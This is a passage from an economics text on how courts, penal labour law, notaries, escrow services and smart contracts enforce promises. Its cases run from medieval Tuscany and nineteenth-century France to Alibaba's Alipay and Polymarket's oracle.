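Profits rose significantly only for the largest quarter of companies. The second quarter borrowed more while the third borrowed less, which the model does not predict. The fall for the smallest quarter is only marginally significant, and it is surprisingly large given how much interest rates rose. The researchers suggest that some small companies lost access to bank loans altogether.

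Other evidence points to scarce lending capacity. After tribunals opened, banks lent more from their city branches and had fewer rural branches. Profits rose more at banks with many city branches in states that had tribunals. Interest rates were still higher three years or more after a tribunal opened, so competition had not yet eliminated the increase.

Slow courts give a struggling firm some insurance, since it can default and keep its assets for years. When courts speed up, small firms may choose to borrow less because they would lose those assets sooner if they failed, an explanation that resembles the argument about forgiveness in colonial India. But this effect alone should have made lending safer and lowered interest rates, and rates rose. Von Lilienfeld-Toal and colleagues accept that both effects may have been at work. They found no sign that the tribunals worked only against large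 borrowers, since repayment improved about equally at companies of all sizes.

Even the small companies in this study had long-term debts averaging about 52 million rupees, far above the tribunals' threshold, and the data contain no shopkeepers or farmers. The study also leaves out companies founded after 1990, some of which may have got their first loans because of the tribunals. Banks may also have hired and trained enough people to bring interest rates down after the period the data cover.

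The small companies lost out because other companies' promises to repay had become more credible, not because of any contract they had signed themselves. A small company that had never missed a payment, and that no bank had threatened to sue, could still have to pay more for its next loan.

### Prison for leaving a job

In Britain until 1875, a worker who broke an employment contract committed a crime, while an employer who broke one faced only a civil suit. These rules, known as Master and Servant law, went back to 1351, when the Black Death had made labour scarce, and Parliament renewed and extended them many times. An 1823 act let magistrates sentence most kinds of manual worker to up to three months' hard labour. An 1867 reform replaced immediate imprisonment with fines, but a court could still order a worker back to his employer and jail him if he refused.

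*Coercive Contract Enforcement* (Naidu and Yuchtman, 2011) collects the records of these cases from 219 districts of England and Wales. Between 1858 and 1875, employers brought more than 10,000 prosecutions a year, which was more than the number for petty theft. To prosecute a worker, an employer paid at most 40 shillings and appeared once before a magistrate. In the sources the paper cites, employers won at least 70% of their cases, and sometimes all of them. Most of the cases in an 1874 parliamentary report were about workers leaving before their contracts ended, and about 3% were against employers.

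Naidu and Yuchtman argue that workers could gain from a law like this. Suppose, with invented figures, that a miner can earn 30 shillings a week elsewhere in a boom and 10 in a slump, and that booms and slumps are equally common. He dislikes risk and would rather have a steady 18 than an uncertain wage that averages 20. An employer who can bear the risk is willing to offer 18 because it pays 8 more than the going rate in a slump but 12 less in a boom, saving 2 a week on average.

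But if the miner is free to quit, he leaves in every boom. The employer then pays 18 in slumps and 30 for a replacement in booms, an average of 24, so it never offers the steady wage. The threat of prison solves this problem by making the miner's promise to stay credible. Fines or lawsuits would work less well, because a worker with no savings can't pay damages.

If this is right, employers should prosecute most when workers have better offers elsewhere. Naidu and Yuchtman tested this using the prices of coal, iron and cotton cloth, which no single employer controlled. When these prices rose by 25%, annual prosecutions per district rose by about 16 in iron-producing counties, almost 7 in coal-producing counties and about 10 in the county with the most textile workers, compared with an average of 48. Prosecutions for vagrancy and begging, which the police brought, did not change with these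 prices, so the increase probably came from employers and workers rather than stricter policing.

After the repeal of 1875, wages rose more in counties where employers had prosecuted more. In the simpler estimates, a county with 70% more prosecutions per head saw wages rise by an extra 1% to 1.5%. The effect was smaller in estimates that also accounted for the previous year's wage. Wages also became more volatile. Before 1875 they had hardly followed the prices of coal, iron and cloth, but afterwards, when the price of coal rose by 10%, wages in coal counties rose by about 1% relative to other counties. Once Naidu and Yuchtman allowed for the stronger link between wages and prices, past prosecutions no longer predicted higher wages, which suggests that workers gained from repeal mainly because their wages rose more in booms.

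These effects are small, and the wage figures are rough because Naidu and Yuchtman estimated many of them from the mix of occupations in each county. Unions were also growing fast in the early 1870s. The prosecution results hold without the boom years after 1871, but some other change around 1875 in the counties that prosecuted heavily could have affected wages.

### Insurance or coercion

The legal historian Robert Steinfeld had already noticed that prosecutions rose when unemployment was low. He is among the historians who describe the law as coercion, even though the economy it governed is often called the birthplace of free labour. In his typical case, an employer complained, the worker was arrested, a magistrate threatened him with prison, and he agreed to go back to work.

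Naidu and Yuchtman accept that employers coerced workers once they had signed, but argue that workers often chose to sign. In 1844, when coal owners replaced a yearly contract with a monthly one, the miners asked for a six-month one. During the boom of 1854, Durham miners asked for yearly contracts again. A witness told Parliament that workers at an ironworks disliked that they might "be turned away at any time." But a witness from the potteries described a worker who wanted to change employers for better pay and couldn't, because manufacturers bound the men for a year and prosecuted every small breach.

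The prosecution figures can't show whether workers had sold their freedom to leave for a steady wage or had never had a real choice, because employers would prosecute more in a boom in either case. The rise in wages after repeal could mean that workers had stopped paying for insurance, or that employers had been underpaying them. Prosecutions responded to prices even in towns, where workers usually had more employers to choose from, though less than in the countryside. That suggests local employers' power explains some of the prosecutions but not all of them.

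Evidence from slumps would be better, because if the contracts were insurance, workers under them should have kept their jobs and wages when trade was bad. Here Naidu and Yuchtman have no figures on individual workers and rely on industry histories that describe employers looking after their workers in hard times.

The model also cannot identify who gained from the contracts, because that depends on how many employers were competing for a worker when he signed. In the worked example, the outside wage averages 0.5. If employers had been keeping all the gain, repeal costs them 0.11 and workers nothing. If competition among employers had passed it all to workers, repeal costs workers the equivalent of 0.2 in wages and employers nothing.

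### Why workers needed Parliament

If workers signed by choice, they could have ended the system by refusing long contracts. Many had less need of these contracts by the 1870s, because wages were higher and unions and friendly societies (mutual insurance clubs) helped members who fell ill. Yet the unions campaigned for repeal. Naidu and Yuchtman give two reasons.

An employer could not bind itself to use the law only against workers who left for better pay. It could also prosecute strikers, because striking in the middle of a contract was a breach. A miner who wanted the steady wage had to accept this risk too, however kind his employer seemed when he signed.

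Second, each worker's contract also affected the others. Suppose that each of 100 miners gains 2 a year from a contract with a steady wage, but that each miner who signs makes a strike harder to organise, which costs every other miner 0.05. Each gains by signing, whatever the rest do. If all of them sign, each loses 4.95 through the other 99 contracts and ends up 2.95 worse off than if nobody had signed. A miner who refuses gives up his 2 and saves each of the others only 0.05. Only a rule that covers everyone can help, and that requires an organisation or a law.

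The unions had some leverage by then. The Reform Act of 1867 had given many working-class men the vote. Parliament legalised unions in 1871, but another act passed that year left much of what strikers did criminal. The Trades Union Congress threatened to run its own candidates in the 1874 election, and politicians of both main parties promised repeal. The Conservatives won and, although many employers supported them, made breach of an employment contract a civil matter in 1875.

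Workers who valued the steady wage also lost something in the repeal. Steinfeld reports that binding contracts disappeared afterwards because employers had little reason to offer them to people who could leave at will. Naidu and Yuchtman regard modern non-compete clauses, which stop a worker from joining a rival firm, as direct descendants of the old law.

### Alternatives before and after signing

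As supporters argue, a better promise can attract someone new to deal with the weaker party, as it does with the costlier rival in the lending example. But critics are right that this can't be taken for granted, and the Sri Lankan predictions suggest that the poorest borrowers have most to lose if nobody new appears. Having many possible partners is also not enough on its own. Indian companies had many banks to choose from, but the smallest still seem to have lost, because all the banks had gained better customers at the same time.

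In Britain the commitment device worked by taking away an alternative, since the miner had to give up the boom wage to get the steady one. That exchange can be fair, but only if he had enough choice when he signed to be paid properly for what he gave up. Because the terms are set at signing, judging the contract by how it treats him during a boom is too harsh, as it ignores what he got in return. His signature alone is not enough to show that the contract was fair, because he may have had few other options.

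Looking at contracts one at a time also misses their effects on other people. The small Indian company and the miner who wanted a union both lost because of promises that other people had made. Naidu and Yuchtman cite a similar result for bonded labour, in which workers pledge their labour to repay a debt: being able to pledge helps a worker who needs credit, but letting all workers pledge more can worsen the terms for all of them.

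None of these studies followed the same people from their first contract to its renewal, when losing an alternative should hurt them most. The Sri Lankan figures come from a simulated reform, the Indian data leave out new companies, and the British wages are county averages. Only the Sri Lankan simulation varied enforcement and competition separately. Researchers could do the same with real borrowers by opening faster courts in some of the districts with one bank and some of those with several, then recording what borrowers paid on their second and third loans.

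The law was also one-sided in both historical cases. Only lenders could start a case in the Indian tribunals, and only workers could go to prison under Master and Servant law. It is therefore hard to know how much of the harm came from strict enforcement and how much from the weaker party's inability to use it. British miners, for example, might have felt differently about yearly contracts if mine owners had also faced three months of hard labour for dismissing a man early.

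## Who runs the enforcement: notaries and escrow services

British magistrates and Indian tribunals worked for the state. Many commitment devices depend instead on an enforcer who earns a living from the deals, such as a notary who draws up contracts for a fee or a company that holds a buyer's money until the goods arrive. These enforcers make it easier for strangers to rely on each other, but they may also become so hard to avoid that they can overcharge or favour whichever side brings them more business.

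### How an executable deed works

A lender with an ordinary contract has to sue a borrower who stops paying. He has to prove the debt at a trial and wait out any appeal before he can send a bailiff to seize her property. In much of continental Europe, the two can instead sign an executable deed before a notary, a trained legal official who draws up contracts and keeps the official copies. The borrower acknowledges the debt in front of the notary when the loan is made, and the law treats her acknowledgement much like a court judgment. If she stops paying, the lender can take the deed straight to the bailiff or the enforcement court. She can still object, but she may have to start the case herself, sometimes while the seizure goes ahead.

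Suppose, with invented figures, that one loan in ten ends in a dispute, and that a trial costs the lender 20 while enforcing a deed without a trial costs 2. The deed saves an average of 1.8 per loan, which competing lenders will pass on to borrowers. Suppose also that in one dispute out of five, a trial would have stopped a wrongful claim that costs the borrower 30 through eviction or a forced sale. Her average loss is then 0.6 per loan. She gains 1.2 by giving up the trial if lenders compete, and loses 0.6 if a single lender keeps the saving. If this happened in two disputes out of three, she would lose even with competition.

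### A judge's order at the signing

Credit grew quickly in Italian towns from the late twelfth century, and the courts were too slow and expensive for thousands of small debts. Creditors began taking debtors to a judge, sometimes on the day of the loan, to admit the debt and be ordered to pay. Roman law treated a person who had confessed in court as already judged, so the creditor could enforce the order without a trial. But every such loan still required a visit to a judge.

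In 1229 Florence let notaries themselves order debtors to pay. The notary gave the order when the parties signed, requiring the debtor, "willing and confessing", to pay by the agreed date. Matthieu Allingri reconstructs this procedure in his chapter of *Giustizia, istituzioni e notai tra i secoli XII e XVII* (2022), edited by Bezzina, Calleri and colleagues. Tuscans called the clause the *guarentigia*. Siena adopted it in 1241, and Arezzo, Volterra, Prato and Pistoia had followed by 1292.

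In Siena, a debtor who missed the due date had fifteen days to pay once the creditor went to the city's judges. He also owed two denari per lira for each month of delay, or 10% a year. If he still did not pay, the city put him under a ban for double the debt and gave the creditor possession of his property. His only defences were a cancelled copy of the contract or another public document that recorded the payment or release. Repaying in cash was no defence without one of these, so a debtor needed a notary's paperwork to prove he had repaid as well as to borrow.

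The notaries' power came from city statutes, which Allingri reads as a political choice by the towns' elites. Earlier historians thought that notaries had developed the clause in their own practice, and that its force came from the title of judge that many of them held. Allingri shows that scholars had misdated the two oldest documents behind this view, and that Sienese notaries used the clause for decades before the title became common among them. Lawyers lost work because of the clause. One medieval collection of legal questions about it opens with a complaint that it reduced advocates' profits, and deals mainly with the few objections a debtor could still raise.

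Tuscan notaries were also supposed to check that some promises were voluntary. When a woman in Florence or Lucca sold family property, a notary who held the title of judge questioned her to make sure nobody was forcing her. He asked only about force, so a woman could pass this test and still get a bad price.

### What French notaries knew

In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, French notaries also arranged loans by matching lenders with borrowers and drawing up the contracts. Their business depended on knowing whom to introduce. They did not take deposits and could not be parties to the contracts they drafted.

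Knowing the borrower mattered more than the interest rate because most loans paid about 5% a year, and the law treated higher rates as usury. If government bonds pay 4%, lenders at 5% match that return only if fewer than one loan in a hundred ends in a total loss. They can't charge risky borrowers more, so they have to avoid them.

Notaries could tell a lender whom to avoid because they kept every contract that they and their predecessors had drawn up (Hoffman, Postel-Vinay and Rosenthal 2011, *History, Geography, and the Markets for Mortgage Loans in Nineteenth-Century France*). From land sales and inheritances they knew who had savings to invest, and from loan contracts and property titles they knew who was already deep in debt. Few outsiders could match this knowledge, and France had no proper public record of loans until nearly a century after the Revolution.

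Notaries had good reasons to share some of what they knew. In a village, a person who wanted to lend 300 francs for four years might wait months for someone who wanted to borrow that amount. A notary who kept his clients to himself would lose them to colleagues who could find a match sooner. In *(A word from) Gilles Postel-Vinay*, a Paris School of Economics interview about this research, Postel-Vinay describes how each notary formed a group of colleagues who were both his partners and his supervisors. If a notary recommended a bad borrower, his colleagues would presumably have been less willing to deal with him again.

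The loan records fit this account, though they don't include the referrals. Hoffman and colleagues used about 55,000 loans from 1840 and 1865. In places with fewer than 2,000 people, only 17% of borrowers had a lender from the same community, and for the rest the median distance to the lender was nine kilometres. The lender lived in the notary's municipality in 59% of loans, and the borrower in 44%. Borrowers therefore travelled more often, which makes sense if their own notary had referred them to the lender's notary.

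### How much they lent

The same three economic historians estimate in *Dark Matter Credit* (2019) that this system let nearly a third of French families borrow in 1740, when there were hardly any banks outside Paris. Their estimates for 1840 are lower, from 13% to about 20% of families, depending partly on how many loans they assume each borrower had. About half of French households could not borrow this way because they had no collateral. In the nineteenth century, labourers and others in the lower classes took out at most 6% of the loans.

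Hoffman, Postel-Vinay and Rosenthal (2015), in *Entry, information, and financial development*, used tax records from 105 local markets to estimate mortgage lending for the whole country:

| | 1807 | 1840 | 1865 | 1899 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New mortgage loans (million francs) | 320 | 774 | 923 | 1,085 |
| Share arranged by notaries | 100% | 97% | 79% | 83% |
| Outstanding mortgage debt as a share of GDP | 10% | 27% | 20% | 25% |

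The 1840 debt was about as large relative to the economy as American mortgage debt was in the 1950s. Women made up 13% of lenders in 1807 and 30% in 1899 (excluding married couples who lent together), which suggests that people with money but few business connections trusted the system.

### Whether notaries could overcharge

French notaries were well placed to form a cartel. They had to buy their offices, and from the 1820s the government cut the number of offices to at most five in each rural canton, a district that usually contained a town and several villages. In the working paper *The Old Economics of Information and the Remarkable Persistence of Traditional Credit*, Hoffman, Postel-Vinay and Rosenthal accept that the three to five notaries in a canton might have reached a "cozy rent sharing agreement". They doubt that such agreements could hold more widely, because France had at least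 10,000 notarial offices and clients could use any of them.

Their figures allow a rough estimate of how well competition between notaries protected clients. An unskilled labourer earned about 2 francs a day, and most people who dealt outside their own municipality stayed within a day's return walk. If the walk to a rival notary cost a client a day's wages, a local cartel could overcharge by about 2 francs before the client left. That is 2% of a 100-franc loan but only 0.04% of a 5,000-franc loan, so competition protected large borrowers better than small ones. The estimate assumes that the second notary could find out whether the client was a good risk, but the first notary had the records.

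De Oliveira (2020), a historian who reviewed the book, is more suspicious of the notaries. He objects to calling the system "peer-to-peer" lending because borrowers and lenders both needed the notary. He also writes that the notary profited greatly from knowing more than his clients did, especially in a crisis. His review gives no figures on fees.

The behaviour of banks is indirect evidence that notaries did not overcharge where there were few of them. If they had, banks should have moved in to undercut them, since banks were free to make mortgage loans. Hoffman and colleagues found instead that markets with five or fewer notaries had fewer banks than other markets, allowing for population, wealth and the amount of notarial lending. However, banks may have stayed away because they couldn't judge the collateral, in which case the notaries' private knowledge would also have protected high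 fees.

The prices of notarial offices would be better evidence. A buyer should pay more for an office that lets him earn more than he could elsewhere, so high prices in cantons with few notaries would suggest that clients there were overpaying. But part of the price would have been for the previous notary's records and clients, which are valuable even without overcharging.

### Notaries against banks

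Banks could spread risk over many loans, and they had cheap deposits to lend. France had 762 bank offices in 1829, and by 1862 most towns of 5,000 to 10,000 people had one. Yet Hoffman and colleagues found that notaries arranged more loans in places where the number of banks rose. Between 1887 and 1889 some notaries lost their offices for fraud or bankruptcy, which should have sent their clients elsewhere, but banks did not open in those places to take over the business.

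The likely explanation is that banks and notaries did different work. Bankers knew merchants' reputations and made 90-day loans, while notaries knew what land was worth and arranged loans lasting several years. A farm that borrowed from a notary's client to expand might also bring business to the local bank. Hoffman and colleagues call their results suggestive, because places with growing demand for credit would have attracted both banks and notaries.

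The Crédit Foncier, a mortgage bank founded in 1852, was a tougher rival to the notaries. It alone could issue bonds backed by mortgages, and investors believed the government stood behind them. By 1869 it held more than half of the outstanding mortgages in Paris. *Retour vers le futur* (2019), a review in the IMF's magazine Finances & Développement, dates the decline in notaries' share of lending to this state guarantee. Outside Paris the decline was slow. In 1899 the Crédit Foncier lent an average of 98,000 francs in each market studied there, while lending through notaries averaged 953,000 francs. The bank relied on the public register of mortgages, and searching it was too expensive for small loans.

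French notaries continued to handle very large sums into the 1930s, even though France by then had a thriving stock market and banks with many branches (Hoffman, Postel-Vinay and Rosenthal 2025, *The Decline of a Great Financial Intermediary*). Interest rates had begun to vary by the late nineteenth century, and inflation after the First World War widened their range to between under 5% and over 15%. In the three cantons studied for that period, mortgage institutions gradually displaced the small players.

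For about two centuries, the notaries kept their position mainly because they knew things that nobody else did. This knowledge also helped borrowers with land find lenders. There is strong evidence that it helped them, but little evidence of what clients paid for that help.

### Mohamed Aziz and his bank

A French notary needed both lenders and borrowers as clients. A modern bank may bring a notary hundreds of mortgages a year, while a borrower brings one or two in a lifetime.

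In 2007 Mohamed Aziz, who earned €1,341 a month, borrowed €138,000 from a Catalan savings bank and pledged his family home in a deed before a notary. The deed set interest on late payments at 18.75% a year. It also let the bank call in the whole loan after a missed payment and calculate for itself how much he owed. Aziz lost his income and stopped paying in 2008. The bank went to the enforcement court, nobody bid at the auction, and the bank took the home for half its appraised value. Under Spanish law a borrower still owed the rest of the debt.

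Spanish procedure let a borrower stop enforcement on only a few grounds, such as that the debt was already paid or the sum was wrong. A borrower who thought the terms were unfair had to bring a separate lawsuit, and the judge in that lawsuit couldn't suspend the eviction. Aziz brought one, and officials evicted him in January 2011 while it was still pending.

In March 2013 the Court of Justice of the European Union held in his case that Spain's rules broke EU law on unfair consumer contracts, because a borrower who won after losing the home would get only money. The court did not object to executable deeds as such. In a Hungarian case in 2015 it accepted that a notary may make a deed enforceable without examining whether its terms are fair, since consumers could still go to court.

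Two months after the Aziz ruling, Spain changed its law to let borrowers challenge unfair terms in the enforcement case itself and to make lenders wait for three missed payments before calling in a loan. But only the bank could appeal the decision on unfair terms, and the EU court struck down that rule too, in 2014.

Spanish courts opened more than 400,000 foreclosure cases between 2008 and 2012, including cases about second homes and business premises. Most of these borrowers had probably stopped paying because of mass unemployment, and a slower procedure would not have given them an income. Quick foreclosure may also have helped them get cheap mortgages. The Aziz ruling is evidence that the procedure could produce unjust evictions, but it does not establish how many of the 400,000 cases were unjust.

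### Confessions of judgment

Some American states allow a harsher version of the executable deed, called a confession of judgment. The borrower admits liability in advance and lets the lender turn the admission into a court judgment without a hearing. A notary may witness the signature, but American notaries mostly just check the signer's identity.

Companies that sell "merchant cash advances" made heavy use of confessions of judgment. These companies pay a small business a lump sum in return for a larger amount taken from its future sales. They argue that this is a purchase rather than a loan, so limits on interest do not apply. If a company alleged a default, it could file the signed confession with a county clerk in New York, who entered a judgment, often within a day. Some owners found out only when their bank accounts froze. In 2018 a *Bloomberg Businessweek* investigation counted more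 than 25,000 such judgments in New York since 2012, worth an estimated $1.5 billion. Many of the businesses had no connection with New York beyond the contract.

The US Supreme Court had upheld a confession of judgment in very different circumstances in *Overmyer v. Frick* (1972). The debtor was a large company with lawyers. It had signed in return for easier payment terms on a debt it already owed, and an Ohio court could reopen the judgment if the company had a real defence. The justices warned that they might decide differently where one side had much less bargaining power and got nothing in return for signing.

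Federal rules have banned confessions of judgment in consumer credit since 1985, but the ban doesn't cover a plumber who borrows for his business. In August 2019 New York stopped lenders from filing confessions with its clerks against people and businesses from outside the state. Lenders can still use them against New York businesses.

The Spanish notary and the New York clerk had little reason to question the lender's claim, and neither had to judge whether the terms were fair. A debtor who wanted the terms reviewed had to find a court willing to do so and hire a lawyer, after he had already lost the money he needed to pay one.

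### Escrow on Taobao

Online shopping raises the same problem as the medieval fair, because buyer and seller may never deal with each other again. Taobao, an online marketplace that the Chinese company Alibaba opened in 2003, had few well-known sellers and many buyers without credit cards. That October it introduced an escrow service, Alipay, which works as follows:

1. The buyer orders and pays Alipay.
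2. Alipay tells the seller that it has the money, and the seller ships the goods.
3. The buyer inspects them and confirms that they have arrived, and Alipay pays the seller. If the buyer does nothing, it pays automatically after a set period.
4. If the buyer complains, Alipay holds the money while the two try to settle. If they can't, Taobao decides.

Suppose a buyer values a camera at 100 and the price is 80. If she pays an unknown seller directly, she gains 20 when he is honest and loses 80 when he isn't, so she should buy only if she thinks he is at least 80% likely to be honest. With escrow, she loses only some time and trouble to a dishonest seller, worth say 5, so she can buy from anyone who is at least 20% likely to be honest. Fraud also becomes unprofitable, so dishonest sellers have less reason to stay. New sellers benefit most, because buyers no longer need to know them. But they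 also take on a new risk, since a dishonest buyer can claim that the goods were faulty.

Taobao overtook eBay's Chinese site within about three years, but escrow was only one reason. Taobao let sellers list goods for free, while eBay charged fees. eBay's site added its own escrow service in 2004 but did not recover its lead. Buyers also came to rely on ratings, so escrow probably mattered most in the first years, when hardly any sellers had them.

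One advantage Alibaba and Alipay gained from running the escrow was custody of the money. If buyers pay in 1 billion yuan a day and the money stays for a week on average, the service holds 7 billion on average, which at 3% interest earns 210 million a year. China's central bank ended most of this income by requiring payment companies to move all such money into accounts with the central bank by January 2019.

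Another was data on what each seller sold, how often buyers complained and how much money came in. From 2010 Alibaba used these records to lend to small sellers who had no property to pledge. Like the French notaries, it had learned who was a good risk by handling other business, but a notary's clients could turn to thousands of other notaries.

Taobao also decided disputes. It wrote the rules, its staff applied them, and from 2012 it let panels of volunteer users vote on some cases. A seller who thought a decision was wrong could appeal within Taobao or sue, but a lawsuit over an 80-yuan sale would not be worthwhile.

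### From escrow to exclusivity

By 2011 Alibaba could change the terms for sellers who had come to depend on it. That October Taobao Mall, its site for established shops (later Tmall), announced that the yearly fee would rise from 6,000 yuan to 30,000 or 60,000, and the deposit from 10,000 yuan to as much as 150,000. Thousands of small sellers protested by ordering goods in bulk from the site's largest shops and then using the site's buyer protection to demand refunds. After the Ministry of Commerce stepped in, Alibaba postponed the increase for existing sellers in good standing.

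In April 2021 China's market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion), or 4% of its 2019 sales in China. The regulator found that since 2015 Alibaba had made sellers choose between its platforms and its rivals'. Sellers who opened shops on competing platforms or joined their sales events could lose their places in Alibaba's own promotions or drop down its search results. (How exclusive contracts can shut out rivals in theory is a matter for a later section.)

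Escrow contributed to this power, but probably not much by 2015. Rival platforms offered buyers similar protection by then, so sellers could leave Alibaba without giving up escrow, but they could not take their customers with them. The regulator put Alibaba's share of Chinese online retail at more than 60% in every year from 2015 to 2019. The punishments it described also worked through search and promotion, which affect how many buyers see a shop, rather than by withholding sellers' money.

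A second case supports this reading. In October 2021 the regulator fined Meituan, a food delivery company, 3.4 billion yuan for demanding exclusivity from restaurants. Meituan never had Alipay's place in Chinese payments, but it had most of the delivery customers. It had also collected deposits from restaurants to secure their promise not to use its rivals, and the regulator ordered it to return 1.29 billion yuan. These deposits worked like Williamson's hostages, except that the promise they secured protected Meituan from competition.

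The regulator noted that sellers had built up transaction, payment and review data on Alibaba's platforms that they could hardly move elsewhere. Escrow produced part of that data and made it believable, since each recorded sale had involved real money. The regulator also named Alibaba's payment business, along with logistics and cloud computing, among the strengths that supported its marketplace. Escrow therefore helped Alibaba attract sellers and made them more reluctant to leave, and Alibaba could punish them because it controlled which shops buyers saw.

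Some programmers propose replacing companies like Alipay with smart contracts, which would hold the money without an intermediary. A marketplace would then lose custody of the money but would still control search.

### Rivals, liability and appeal

Competition restrains an enforcer only if its clients can leave without losing what they have built up. A French landowner could go to another notary, where his land was worth just as much, but a Taobao seller who opened a shop on another site could not take his ratings with him. Researchers could measure how much this matters by comparing what French notaries charged for similar loans in cantons with three notaries and in cantons with five, and in cantons near to and far from a rival town. They could also study what happened after Taobao began to accept WeChat Pay, Alipay's main competitor, in September 2024. If Alipay had been an important source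 of Alibaba's power over sellers, Taobao sellers' terms should have improved relative to those of sellers on platforms that had always accepted both.

Liability gives enforcers a reason to be careful if someone checks on them. French notaries have their accounts and legal work inspected every year, and the reports go to the public prosecutor, according to the Conseil supérieur du notariat's *Organization of the Notariat*. A dissatisfied client can go to a free mediator, to the head of the local chamber of notaries or to the prosecutor, as Notaires de France explains in *How to settle a dispute with a notary*. Notaries elect the chambers that organise the inspections, so the profession largely polices itself. Liability came late for Alibaba, which was fined about six years after the conduct began. A Beijing court did not order it to compensate its rival JD.com until December 2023. By then,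 a seller who had left the other platforms in 2015 had lost years of sales there.

The right to appeal protected people only if an appeal could stop a seizure in time, and Aziz's lawsuit could not. Spain's 2013 reform should have made foreclosure slower and mortgages slightly more expensive. Researchers could compare how often Spanish judges found an unfair term after the reform with how much new mortgage rates rose. If judges rejected many lenders' claims that would previously have gone through, and rates hardly rose, the old procedure had harmed borrowers for little benefit.

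New York's reform is even better suited to a test, because it protected businesses in other states and left New York businesses exposed. If confessions of judgment made credit cheaper, cash advances should have become more expensive after August 2019 for out-of-state businesses relative to similar New York ones. If prices moved together, the cash advance companies had kept the benefit. The pandemic shut many small businesses seven months later, so the comparison would work best for advances made before March 2020.

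## Whether automatic enforcement removes the enforcer: smart contracts and remote lockouts

Alibaba could settle disputes between buyers and sellers because its payment service held the money. Smart contracts are meant to let strangers trade without giving any company that control. The American computer scientist Nick Szabo proposed them in *Smart Contracts* (1994) as software that would execute the terms of a contract and reduce the need for trusted intermediaries.

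Szabo later described the vending machine as the primitive ancestor of smart contracts. It accepts coins from anyone and dispenses a drink at the displayed price, and breaking into it costs more than the coins inside are worth. Szabo hoped to build the same logic into more valuable property. For example, a car bought on credit could return control of its keys to the bank if the buyer stopped paying. But even a vending machine has an owner who sets the prices and holds the key to the coin box, and a customer whose drink gets stuck has to call the owner.

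### An escrow sale in code

Most smart contracts run on a blockchain, a ledger of which many computers each keep a copy. The computers also run the programs stored on the ledger, and they accept only results that follow from the code. On Ethereum, the best-known blockchain for this purpose, the sale of the 80-yuan camera could work like this:

1. The seller publishes a program that will pay him when the courier reports delivery, or refund the buyer if no report arrives within 30 days. The buyer can read the code before she agrees.
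2. She sends the program digital money worth 80. Neither she nor the seller can now withdraw it.
3. The seller ships the camera.
4. An oracle, the source that tells a smart contract what happened in the outside world, reports the delivery. It could be software that copies the courier's tracking record onto the ledger.
5. The program checks the report against the condition and pays the seller.

When the courier records a delivery, the program pays the seller without anyone's approval, and nobody can stop it. But the record shows only that a parcel arrived, so the program pays even if the box contains a brick. The buyer and seller could let a third person choose between payment and refund, but that person would be doing the same job as Taobao's dispute staff.

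The program also controls only what is on the ledger. It can't seize the seller's house or make him ship a camera, and the buyer has to deposit the full 80 in advance. Smart contracts therefore work best when both sides owe something digital, as in a swap of one cryptocurrency for another.

### A contract that nobody can reopen

Holden and Malani (2019), in *Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem in Contracts?*, see an advantage in a program that nobody can stop. If neither side can change a contract, neither can demand better terms after the other has invested. (Both had consulted for a blockchain start-up.)

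Their main legal example is *Alaska Packers v. Domenico*. The Alaska Packers' Association hired fishermen in San Francisco for $50 for the season plus two cents for each salmon, and took them by ship to its cannery in Alaska. There the men refused to fish for less than $100 plus the two cents. The company agreed but later refused to pay the increase, and the men sued. The trial court ruled for the fishermen because the company had accepted the new terms. In 1902 an appeals court ruled for the company because the men had offered nothing new in return.

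The facts don't show clearly which court was right. The men may honestly have thought the nets were bad, since they had learned never to reuse a net and the company had bought a new, reusable type. But they had also met other fishermen who were earning twice as much, and the catch that season was exceptionally large.

If a court upholds every change to a contract, it rewards hold-up and companies will hesitate to pay for the voyage, but refusing all changes also blocks those that both sides need when costs really rise. Judges often lack the evidence to tell hold-up from a real rise in costs.

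The parties can't easily stop themselves from reopening the deal. They could agree on a heavy penalty for doing so, but courts often refuse to enforce a penalty larger than the actual loss. If the penalty goes to one of the parties, it distorts that party's incentives. If it goes to an outsider, both parties gain by agreeing to cancel it. Holden and Malani therefore imagine a machine that burns a party's cash if that party breaks the rules or if a judge tries to switch the machine off. A smart contract could do this more cheaply by sending the money to random accounts and publishing their passwords, so that anyone can take it.

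They use invented figures for Apple and Corning, which makes glass for Apple's phones, to show what such a penalty could achieve. The glass costs Corning 16 to make and is worth 32 to Apple. Corning can spend 5 to cut its cost to 10, and Apple can spend 5 to raise the value of the glass to 40. If both invest, the surplus after paying for the investments is 20 instead of 16. But if the companies set the price afterwards and split the gain equally, Corning gets back only 3 of its 5 and Apple only 4, so neither invests and each ends up with 8.

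Suppose instead that the contract lets Apple make one final offer. If Corning refuses it, Corning can insist on delivering five-sixths of the order for 23.33. That right is worth 5 more to Corning if it has cut its costs, just enough to repay its investment. Apple keeps the full 8 from its own investment, because it has to offer Corning only as much as Corning could get by refusing. Both invest, and each ends up with 10. The scheme works only if Apple can't make a second offer, so the contract needs a penalty that the two companies can't cancel.

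### Side deals and surprises

Apple and Corning could still obey the program and undo its result in a second contract, for instance by agreeing on a lower price for the next order. Holden and Malani suggest that the program could monitor the ledger and the firms' bank accounts and messages, and penalise later trades on suspicious terms. They accept that this could punish honest trades and would miss a conversation between two employees.

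They describe other limits too. The penalty works only if the party has enough money to lose, so, like a hostage, it favours people who already own something. The program can't forgive an honest mistake, such as sending a draft offer by accident. Small disagreements about what the glass is worth can make these schemes fail, especially the more complicated ones.

Unexpected events are harder to handle. Suppose a supplier promises to deliver a part or pay $150, and a hurricane destroys his factory. A court might excuse him, but a smart contract would transfer the $150 anyway. Holden and Malani count this predictability as an advantage because the parties can write exceptions into the code, but they can do so only for events they have thought of.

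The Alaska case shows the drawback, again with invented figures. Each man's catch is worth 300 to the company, and he has signed for 100. He values the effort of fishing at 60 with good nets and 120 with bad ones. Before sailing, the company deposits a large sum that it will lose if it ever pays more than 100. If the nets are good, he gains nothing by demanding more, so he fishes. If they are bad, he would lose 20 by fishing, so he stops. The company would pay him 150, but it can't without losing the deposit, so together they miss out on a gain of 180.

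This deposit works like the bet in Schelling's house example, except that no friend can release the company from it. It protects the company from the fishermen but doesn't help fishermen if the company gives them bad nets. Those fishermen would need a program that fined the company for bad nets, and someone would have to inspect the nets.

### Who reports the facts

Polymarket, a website where people bet on news events, holds large sums of money in smart contracts and relies on the UMA oracle to report who won. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) explains the procedure. Someone puts down a deposit and states the outcome. If nobody objects within a set time, between two hours and two days, the program accepts the statement. If somebody does, people who own UMA tokens vote over the next two to four days, and voters on the losing side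 forfeit some of their tokens.

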